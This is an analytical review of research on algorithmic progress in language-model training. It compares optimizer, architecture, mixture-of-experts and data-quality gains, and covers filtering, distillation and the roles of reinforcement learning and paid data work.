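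The same sensitivity makes it hard to tell from exponents whether Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. From 0.13 to 1.2 billion parameters, with text growing in proportion, compute rises about 85-fold. In the simple gain function, a fall in the gain from 1.4 to 1.1 over that range requires AdamW's exponent to be only about 5% steeper than Muon's. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* that ordinary fits cannot reliably detect such a difference. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters in more than 250 runs and first fitted a separate scaling law to each optimizer. The fits gave AdamW a data exponent of 0.38 and Muon one of 0.27. They also gave Muon a lower floor, 1.90 against 2.11, although the floor should not depend on the optimizer. Very different combinations of floor, coefficient and exponent matched the runs almost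 equally well, so the gap between the fitted exponents is not strong evidence that Muon's advantage shrinks.

Volkova and colleagues then gave all the optimizers the same exponents and floor, so that they differed only in constant multipliers on model size and data. Muon behaved like AdamW with 2.1 times as much text in one family of models and 1.4 times as much in another. When they fitted both versions to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the version with shared exponents had less than half the error of the other version. A constant gain is built into the shared version, so its fit does not prove that the gain is constant, but its better predictions are some evidence that it is. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) left the exponents free and still found them nearly identical, at about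 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. At the loss where it compared them, Muon had a gain of 1.55 times and the modified version had a gain of 2.01 times.

Two other studies hint at gains that grow with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that carefully tuning the older way of setting Muon's weight decay removed about 90% of a newer method's benefit in small models. The remaining benefit rose from 10% to 21% of its original size as the number of active parameters grew eightfold. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) found much larger scaling exponents for matrix-based methods in a simplified model where only the last layer learns. With data resembling natural language, the exponent was 0.31 for their stand-in for Muon and 0.16 for their stand-in for AdamW. These exponents relate loss to model size rather than compute, and Ramani and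 Jain leave open whether the difference holds in real language models.

On balance, the evidence suggests that well-tuned matrix-based optimizers give a roughly constant gain up to about 1.5 billion parameters. The shrinkage that Wen and colleagues measured may still be real, and frontier models are far larger than those tested. The difference matters only modestly for the history of algorithmic progress, because optimizer gains of 1.1 times and 1.4 times are both small next to the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, which had already reached 29 times in small experiments.

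## Breaking down the gains from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues' extrapolated gain of 22,000 times combines a decade of changes in method into one number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and have since revised, tries to break that gain down by innovation. They measured individual innovations in small training runs, compared how fast LSTMs and Transformers improve as runs grow, and extended the results to the compute of 2023. They can account for a gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two innovations that help more in larger training runs.

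### Swapping parts in a small Transformer

An ablation removes one component of a system to see how much it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP to train, and replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared how much compute each needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

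| Older part | Newer part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each block | Normalization before each block | 1.87× |
| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17× |
| Layer normalization | RMS normalization | 1.09× |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05× |

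Normalization keeps the numbers passing through the network in a steady range, position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens, and the activation is the nonlinear step inside each layer. SGD, the simplest common optimizer, uses one learning rate for all parameters. All of these gains are below 2x, and most are smaller than those claimed in the papers that introduced the methods.

The gains from separate changes also don't multiply. If they did, undoing four of the changes together (the activation, the position encoding, the schedule, and both the type and place of normalization) would have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55. But when Gundlach and colleagues built this "retro" Transformer, which is close to the original 2017 design, it needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product of the separate gains is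 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this gap to the parts of a design suiting one another. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping single parts exaggerates what each one contributed.

Some of this shortfall may come from using curves fitted across many model sizes, which give the figures of 1.33 and 7.9. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9 instead. By those figures, the gains from the four newer changes come fairly close to multiplying, and only the longer jump from the LSTM falls far short.

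Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-e Guess*, instead added new parts to an old design. Their paper is the first version of the study by Sanderson and colleagues that sorted advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent. They trained a scaled-down GPT-2, which Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, puts at about 165 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, a twelfth of the number required for the full-size version. Layer normalization gave a gain of 2.2 to 2.4, and rotary encoding gave 1.4 to 1.5.

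The third compute-independent advance, FlashAttention, scored below 1, at 0.7 to 0.8, even though it cut training time by about a quarter by reorganizing how attention uses a chip's memory. Foley and colleagues estimated FLOP from how busy the chips were, so a method that keeps chips busier appeared to waste compute. Their abstract reports a gain of up to 3.5 times from all three advances, but the detailed results in the same version give 3.0 to 3.1.

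Even the lower figure exceeds the 2.4 to 2.8 predicted by multiplying the separate gains, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' combined gain fell short of the product. Both results can be true if the parts work better together, because removing one from a finished design then loses more than its share of the gain, while adding one to a bare design contributes less.

Foley and colleagues compare the 3.5-fold gain with a 10- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer, which they calculated from the paper that introduced it. On translation, a base Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. A larger Transformer matched a group of older models with about a fiftieth of their compute. The first comparison gives a ratio of 23 rather than 10, and the later version of the study raised the range to 20 to 50.

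Josephson, a member of the team, concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That figure is a share of the raw multiplier, which exaggerates the contribution of the largest advance. If the Transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain and the other three advances together gave a 3.5-fold gain, the Transformer's share of their combined gain is about 65 to 76% on a logarithmic scale. The comparison also mixes a translation test with a language-modelling test, and it measures the Transformer against different rivals at different scales. It shows that the Transformer was a large advance, but not that its gain grows with compute.

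### Three families of models

To test for growth, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTMs had about 20 million. They trained every model on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with 40 tokens per parameter. They used twice the usual ratio so that no run would stop before it had made the best use of its compute. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips.

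For each family they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

retro Transformer: 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

modern Transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The Transformers' exponents are about a third larger than the LSTM's, so by the gain function derived earlier, the retro Transformer's lead over the LSTM a little more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

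The two Transformer curves are nearly parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements that separate them as scale-invariant. They found the same for the choice between SGD and AdamW. But the fitted exponents of the two curves differ by 0.004, more than the stated error of the fits. If that difference held, the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one would grow by about 70% over five orders of magnitude. Over the same range, the retro Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow more than fortyfold.

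### Extending the curves to 2023

The other scale-dependent innovation is the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text to the Chinchilla rule. In the form that Gundlach and colleagues use, Kaplan's rule for the parameters N and tokens D at compute C is

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

For the Chinchilla rule they minimize the loss in Hoffmann's scaling law with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives

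N = 1.34 · (C/6)^0.45

D = 0.74 · (C/6)^0.55

With 10²² FLOP of training compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model with about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla rule calls for about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. According to Hoffmann's law, the Kaplan model's loss would be about 0.54 above the floor, with four-fifths of that due to too little text. The Chinchilla model's loss would be 0.45 above the floor, with limited text and limited model size contributing about equally.

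Gundlach and colleagues take their 2023 compute figure, about 10²² FLOP, from the trend among notable models. The largest runs that year used far more. Their breakdown at the trend level is as follows.

| Change | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | Small runs, extrapolated |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | Calculated from Hoffmann's law |
| Everything else | 2.6× | Mostly an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models |
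| Total | about 3,360× | |

The 3.7-fold gain from correcting Kaplan's rule does not add to the total. All the models in the experiments had plenty of text, so the measured gap between LSTM and retro Transformer already includes the benefit of dividing compute well between model size and data. That gap is roughly 1,300 times at 10²² FLOP on the fitted curves, and Gundlach and colleagues split it into factors of 352 for a Transformer built by Kaplan's rule and 3.7 for correcting the rule. If few developers ever followed Kaplan's rule, the 3.7 would count as part of the Transformer's gain.

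The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave total gains of 6,930 times for 2023 and 21,400 times for 2025, and the paper's ICML 2026 abstract still gives the 2023 figure. The revision halves that figure. In it, Gundlach and colleagues describe the gains from the smaller innovations as approximately constant within the range they tested, rather than as constant, and they now show how much the total changes under other assumptions.

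The 88% share of the gain attributed to innovations whose benefit grows with scale includes the benefit they already gave in the smallest runs. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, moving from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a gain of 7.9 times, or about 16 times with the assumed doubling for mixture-of-experts models. The remaining factor of about 210 appears only as compute rises to the level of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, growing compute therefore produced about two-thirds of the total by amplifying existing gains.

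### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the forecast for 2023 extrapolates their curve by five orders of magnitude. It extrapolates the LSTM's curve by about eight, because an LSTM would need about 10²⁵ FLOP to match a retro Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP.

Over such distances, a small error in the exponents can greatly change the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% wider or narrower while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Keeping the coefficients fixed instead gives a range from 17 to 2.16 million times, but this is too pessimistic because it also changes the predicted losses in the range where they had measurements. The statistical error of the LSTM fit is much smaller, about 0.001 in the exponent, which would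 move the total by around 40%. The larger worry is that the LSTM may not have had the best possible training at every size, which can't be determined from the fit.

Gundlach and colleagues took some care in tuning the LSTM. They started with settings that Melis and colleagues had published in 2017 for a model of about 10 million parameters, then tested eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes to find the best. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it memorizing a small dataset. Dropout hurt performance when web text was abundant, and removing it cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Keeping the 2017 settings unchanged would have made the Transformer's lead look much bigger.

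That episode also shows how much one setting can matter, as does SGD's reputation. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale a Transformer with SGD on batches of more than 128 passages, but with batches of 64 and the right momentum, SGD came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW. They concede that a better recipe for LSTMs could narrow the gap or change the exponent. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have given LSTMs far less attention.

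Depth may also have held the LSTMs back. All the LSTMs in the main comparison have a single layer, while the Transformers get deeper as they get wider. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a smaller exponent. This settles the question for models of this size, but it is little evidence about LSTMs with billions of parameters, for which one layer would be an odd choice.

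However, the short text may have put the Transformer at a disadvantage. It worked with passages of only 128 tokens, and the LSTM's training signal reached back 32. Longer passages would probably favour the Transformer, which does not depend on a running summary of earlier text as the LSTM does.

Evidence from other studies on the exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues' exponent for Transformers is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another team found with the same tokenizer and similar data. Hoffmann's runs gave 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer, so the exponent depends on more than the architecture. There is less evidence to compare for LSTMs. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol found a steeper exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs, in their case in speech models. In translation, however, Bansal and colleagues found that loss falls with more data at about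 the same rate for Transformers and for a hybrid with LSTM parts.

The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The Transformer's lead widened from about 8 times to 29 within the experiments themselves, and the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried. The total of 3,360 could be anywhere from several hundred to a few tens of thousands.

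### The missing factor of 6.5

The historical gain of 22,000 times is about 6.5 times the 3,360 in this breakdown. The experiments could not have captured the whole historical gain because every model used the same text and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study that found a poor tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%, and another that found most common web datasets differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. Gains of that size from both sources would together account for a factor of five.

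The list also leaves out any progress made on LSTMs between 2012 and 2017, because its starting point, an LSTM with settings from 2017, represents that whole period.

Ho and colleagues' central rate implies a gain of about 7,400 times, only 2.2 times the gain Gundlach and colleagues found. Given the uncertainty in both estimates, there may be no real gap to explain. Their rough agreement is also weak evidence for either one, since both depend on long extrapolations.

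### Mixture-of-experts models

The assumed twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models is the weakest item in the breakdown. Gundlach and colleagues did not test these models, which are hard to train at very small sizes, and chose 2 as an upper bound based on earlier comparisons. In most later scaling laws, the gain is higher and grows with compute.

In 2022 Clark and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models grow, until ordinary dense Transformers overtake them at around a trillion parameters. But they trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, attribute the result to that choice. They argue that larger models end up badly undertrained when the dataset stays fixed, and that mixture-of-experts models suffer more from this.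 The argument is plausible, but their fitted formula does not reproduce the reversal, because with 130 billion tokens it favours mixture-of-experts models at any realistic size.

Krajewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments, varying the amount of training text from 16 to 130 billion tokens, the total model size from 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters, and how finely they divided the experts in mixture-of-experts models. Splitting each expert in two and sending each token to twice as many experts keeps the number of active parameters the same but gives the model more combinations to choose from. The researchers estimate that, with the best settings, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this multiple exceeds 40 when the training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP.

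The second figure is a long extrapolation. It is also based on a loss floor of 0.47, while estimates in the studies that Gundlach and colleagues collected range from about 1.7 to 2.0. As with the optimizers discussed above, an error in the floor can distort the exponents.

*Towards Greater Leverage*, from a team at Ant Group, reports smaller gains, based on more experiments. The team varied the share of experts active for each token from 0.8% to 100% and retuned the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget. At every budget, a smaller active share gave a lower loss. But dividing the network into too many experts raised the loss, because very small experts did worse. The sevenfold gain mentioned earlier comes from the team's fitted formula, at 10²² FLOP with 3.1% of the experts active. It rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

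To check the prediction, the team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. This is real evidence at a useful scale, but a stronger dense baseline was possible. The dense model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times what the Chinchilla rule suggests, so a larger dense model trained on less text could probably have reached the same loss with less compute.

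Other estimates are lower. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling family of models, gives an average gain of about 3 times, again rising with compute. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the example of a 40% saving in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, equivalent to a gain of 1.7 times. Published figures at that level of compute therefore range from 1.7 to 20. Part of this spread must come from differences in model design. Krajewski and colleagues' models have about 64 times as many parameters in their expert layers as they use on any one token, which requires a lot of memory that a FLOP count doesn't measure.

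Growth with scale is the more consistent finding, but the growth is slow. The gain doubles over five orders of magnitude in Krajewski and colleagues' results and roughly triples over the same range in the Ant Group formula, compared with more than fortyfold for the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. It is unclear from theory whether the growth should continue. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, not its exponents. The gain would then stay roughly the same at every scale.

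Forethought takes the two larger estimates as a sign that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence. Forethought seems right about the classification. Counting the assumed doubling as scale-dependent rather than scale-invariant raises the scale-dependent share of the logarithmic gain from 88% to about 97%, even with the size of the gain unchanged. Replacing the doubling with a sevenfold gain would also raise the total to nearly 12,000-fold and close most of the gap with the historical estimate.

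The larger number applies to a later period, though. Krajewski and colleagues published in 2024 and the Ant Group team in 2025, so Gundlach and colleagues exclude the newer designs from their count. A laboratory today might get a gain of 7 from mixture-of-experts models, but few of the models behind the historical estimate can have benefited from it.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these measurements cover only pretraining loss. The most important change since 2023 has been reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models use more computation every time they answer a question. They leave this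 shift out of their breakdown because it came after 2023.

Nobody has published a function relating this gain to training compute. Forethought gives two reasons to think it grows with scale. First, reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. In 100 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will almost always fail every time and learn nothing, while one that succeeds once in ten tries will have about ten good answers to learn from. Second, several studies have found that small models level off far below larger, longer-trained ones and do not learn the same variety of problem-solving behaviour. Forethought considers strong scale dependence rather likely but calls the evidence suggestive.

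Both reasons concern how capable a model is before reinforcement learning starts, and compute is only one way to make a model more capable. A small model trained on better text, or on worked solutions written by a larger model, could also succeed often enough to learn. Needing a minimum level of ability doesn't mean the gain keeps growing with scale. Reinforcement learning might do nothing below some scale and then multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale above it.

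A clean experiment would be hard to design. Reinforcement learning comes last, after the choice of data and one or more earlier stages of training, and each of these would have to be held constant or retuned at every size. It may also be most valuable for helping models with problems unlike those they trained on, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that. Josephson adds that work on these later stages often uses smaller models and many more experiments than work on pretraining does, so results about how pretraining depends on scale may not apply.

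## Better data as the source of the gains

Gundlach and colleagues relied on other studies to estimate the gain from better data. Alex Fogelson, a coauthor, has said that they do not claim data explains whatever their breakdown leaves out. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that data explains most of the gains.

### Millidge's argument

Millidge divides the residual that forecasters call algorithmic progress into algorithms and data, and argues that data is a large part of it. Millidge starts from the premise that only two recent changes to the algorithms themselves have had a big effect: reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and mid-training, an extra stage of training on selected text late in the process. Both depend on carefully built datasets. Other changes, such as the Muon optimizer, are minor by comparison.

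Over the same years, developers moved from training on nearly raw web pages to training on heavily filtered text, and then on synthetic text that other models write for the tasks that benchmarks test. Millidge believes that a model of GPT-4's size would score much worse on every benchmark if it had been trained on GPT-3's dataset, even with that dataset expanded to the right length. Nobody has released such a model, so gains from data are easy to mistake for gains from scale or algorithms.

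The closest real comparison is between Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. Their architectures and training methods are almost the same, yet Qwen3 is far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Millidge also points to spending on labelled data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI laboratories.

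Millidge acknowledges arguing from experience in the field rather than from detailed evidence, and the examples are weaker than they look. Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better, so the comparison with Llama 2 does not hold compute fixed. Laboratories' spending on data shows that they want it, but not how much compute it saves them. Epoch AI still calls Millidge's argument the best case for the data explanation that it knows of, and notes that models kept improving over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on larger training runs cannot easily explain that improvement.

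How much better one dataset is than another also depends on the test. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark measures. *LLMs on the Line* (2025), a study of more than 6,000 saved models, gives this point some experimental support. It found that the choice of pretraining data had the largest effect on how training loss translates into test loss, while architecture had little effect. LLaMA, a Transformer, and Mamba, which has a quite different design, showed almost the same relationship between the two losses when trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. An architecture can still reduce the compute needed to reach a given training loss, but the data largely determines how well a model with that loss does on a test.

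Millidge's argument therefore applies better to estimates of progress that use benchmarks than to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which used loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank text. A training set full of worked mathematics problems would do little to lower a model's loss on that text.

### Crossing old recipes with new data

Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one published model recipe (an architecture with its optimizer and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and the collections ran from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains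 about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb draws on a far larger share of the web and uses a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best split of compute between model size and amount of training text in each case. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss would have been an unfair measure for models trained on different text. The compute-equivalent gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP were as follows.

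| What improved, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19× to 1.29× |
| Training data | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45× to 1.57× |
| Both together | about 15×, from the yearly rate | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

Patel and Han conclude that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is about 1.9 to 1.

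They also conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and found that a model with one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each dataset, added together, explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The compute figures are less consistent with independence. Independent gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes should multiply to about 44-fold, but the combined gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15-fold over six years. Better recipes could apparently have achieved some of what better data did. The Shapley average would still give data about 72% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale, so the finding that data mattered more in these runs holds despite the overlap.

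The result depends a good deal on which recipe and dataset represent each year. The Pile, which mixes web text with scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because few of its sources help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect it to outperform OpenWebText in larger runs because OpenWebText is so small. One newer recipe, NeoX, also fell behind GPT-2 at the largest budget, though not at the smaller ones. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, so they think the true uncertainty about the recipes is greater than the ranges in the table.

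Their doubts about the size of the experiment are more serious. A joint gain of 1.57 times a year is well below the usual estimate of about 3, and they suspect that their runs were too small to show much benefit from newer recipes. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens, so better tokenizers and methods for handling long text could not contribute. They also argue that compute-equivalent gain is the wrong measure of much of the work on models. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory, and researchers have spent much of their time fixing these problems. A method that prevents a failure at 10²⁵ FLOP may give no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the failure never happens.

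The choice of data still makes a clear difference in much larger runs, though it too might matter less at larger scale, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, with nearly 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. The average score on ten tests was 60.1 with Nvidia's own filtered data, 57.0 with a dataset called DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the architectural change the paper proposes. All three datasets are modern and carefully filtered, so a comparison with OpenWebText might have shown a larger gap. But a difference in scores is not a compute-equivalent gain, so the comparison does not show whether the 12-fold figure would hold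 at this scale.

### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) gives a second comparison between 2019 and the present. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy used nanochat, a small open project for training language models, to produce a model that slightly outscored GPT-2 on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 Google chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy's run took about three hours on eight Nvidia chips and cost $73, about 1/600 as much. He credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

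In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and engineering that makes fuller use of the chips for 2.5, which multiply to 600. The hardware figure follows from an estimate that computation per dollar improves by 30% a year. The other figures are a quick consistency check by Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models.

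Without the factors for hardware and chip utilization, which a FLOP count doesn't include, the cost fell 40-fold, and data accounts for 56% of that on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes's factors of 8 and 5 are fairly close to the 12.0 and 3.7 that Patel and Han measured seven months later. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both comparisons start from pages linked on Reddit and use tests of knowledge and reasoning, which modern filters select for.

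The nanochat project has since produced a more direct test. In March 2026 its contributors replaced FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a speedup of nearly 1.4 times. The two previous improvements, which changed the number format and the batch size among other things, had together saved about 10%.

### Filtering when compute is plentiful

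Much of the progress in web data has come from filtering. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines a common method in which developers collect a small set of good documents and train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary web pages. They then score every page and keep the highest-scoring fraction. In effect, the method favours the kinds of good document that look least like the rest of the web, not simply pages that resemble the good set.

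Filtering also reduces the amount of text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether the quality or the amount of text matters more when a developer has a fixed pool of web pages and as much compute as it wants. They took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half of the text and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept about 2%. They trained models on each version, repeating the text many times if that helped.

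At low compute, training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did better with it than with the four looser filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version.

Mohri and colleagues then deliberately worsened the data by adding documents with their words in random order. This hurt the smallest model, but models with 330 million parameters and enough training did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except when the scrambled text was eight times as long as the original. A scrambled page about France still shows that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear together, and a large enough model can learn from that without getting worse at normal word order.

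These experiments used at most 10 billion tokens of raw text and did not cover mixture-of-experts models, synthetic data or later stages of training. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from them to the 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl. They estimate that training on unfiltered text would start to give better results than training on RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the text, at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they estimate for today's largest pretraining runs. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce.

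Forethought is right that the gain from filtering a fixed pool of text shrinks with compute, but the filtered versions lose partly because the model has to reread the same pages. If a developer could always find new pages, the filter might keep its advantage. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens chosen from three large web datasets. A filtered selection gave significantly better results on eight tests than a random selection of the same size.

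Filtering therefore seems to have been a real source of gains up to 2025. The gain may already be smaller at the frontier than in Patel and Han's runs, because it can shrink long before it disappears. Frontier developers also train their models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule suggests, to make them cheaper to run, so they use up good text sooner.

The measured gain from better data can also depend on the metric. Mohri and colleagues cite work in which filtering with a quality classifier improved benchmark scores but not the loss on high-quality text. The same filter could therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain when measured by benchmark scores and none when measured by that loss.

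### The teacher's compute

In distillation, a small model called the student learns to match the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of the compute. That is a gain of about 33 times by the usual count, which includes only the compute used to train the student. A developer starting from nothing would also have to train BERT, and the two runs together take 103% of BERT's compute, so there is no gain when both are counted.

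The right figure depends on how many students share the teacher. If ten students shared it and the saving was the same for each, each student would account for a tenth of the teacher's compute plus its own 3%, and the gain would be about eightfold.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when distillation saves compute if the teacher's training is included. They used teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already existed or had other uses, but only up to a level of compute that rises with the size of the student. If a developer had to train the teacher for just one student, ordinary training was better. A stronger teacher could also produce a worse student if the gap in ability between them was too large.

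Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training that has enough data and compute. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but does little to extend them. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation would let the developer match that model's ability with less compute, but not build a more capable model with the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

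Distillation particularly affects estimates that track the smallest training run able to reach a given level of ability, since small models are often distilled. It cannot explain all the measured progress, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast rates. Byrnes thinks distillation matters more for the computation needed to run models, and considers it the main reason that computation has fallen about threefold a year for answers of a given quality.

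Synthetic data raises the same problem. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a model with 8 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the text takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and training takes 4.8 × 10²², so the usual count, which covers only training, includes about a quarter of the total. Part of what looks like progress in data is therefore growth in compute that the usual count leaves out.

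### What data progress is made of

Crediting a gain to better data doesn't explain how the data improved. In an August 2026 debate with Patel, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguished research on data from spending on experts to write or label it. He attributes almost all of the improvement in pretraining data to research. The move from OpenWebText to FineWeb, for instance, required better knowledge of which text helps and a lot of tedious filtering, but no expert had to write anything. Greenblatt would call this an algorithmic improvement, since researchers can study it with some chips and no specialist knowledge of the documents' subjects.

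Patel and Han's results fit this view. Most of their datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, so most of the 12-fold gain must have come from collecting, cleaning and choosing text that was already public. Their experiment has no bearing on the value of experts, whose work mainly goes into later stages of training.

Modern filtering also uses compute. According to *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, developers usually train a classifier on good documents that they picked by hand or that a language model scored highly. The MiniCPM4 team hypothesized that text which improves a language model will also train a good filter, and refined its classifier over several rounds. For the final pass over the web, it used fastText, a very simple classifier, because running a language model on every page would have taken far more compute. The result depended on curators'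 judgement, experiment compute and the output of earlier models, and no one has measured how much each contributed.

The role of paid experts is more controversial. In the debate, Patel argued that developers would have struggled to make GPT-3.5 much better at coding without experts, and cited a press report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks. Greenblatt replied that laboratories spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel countered that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is only 1.5% of GDP.

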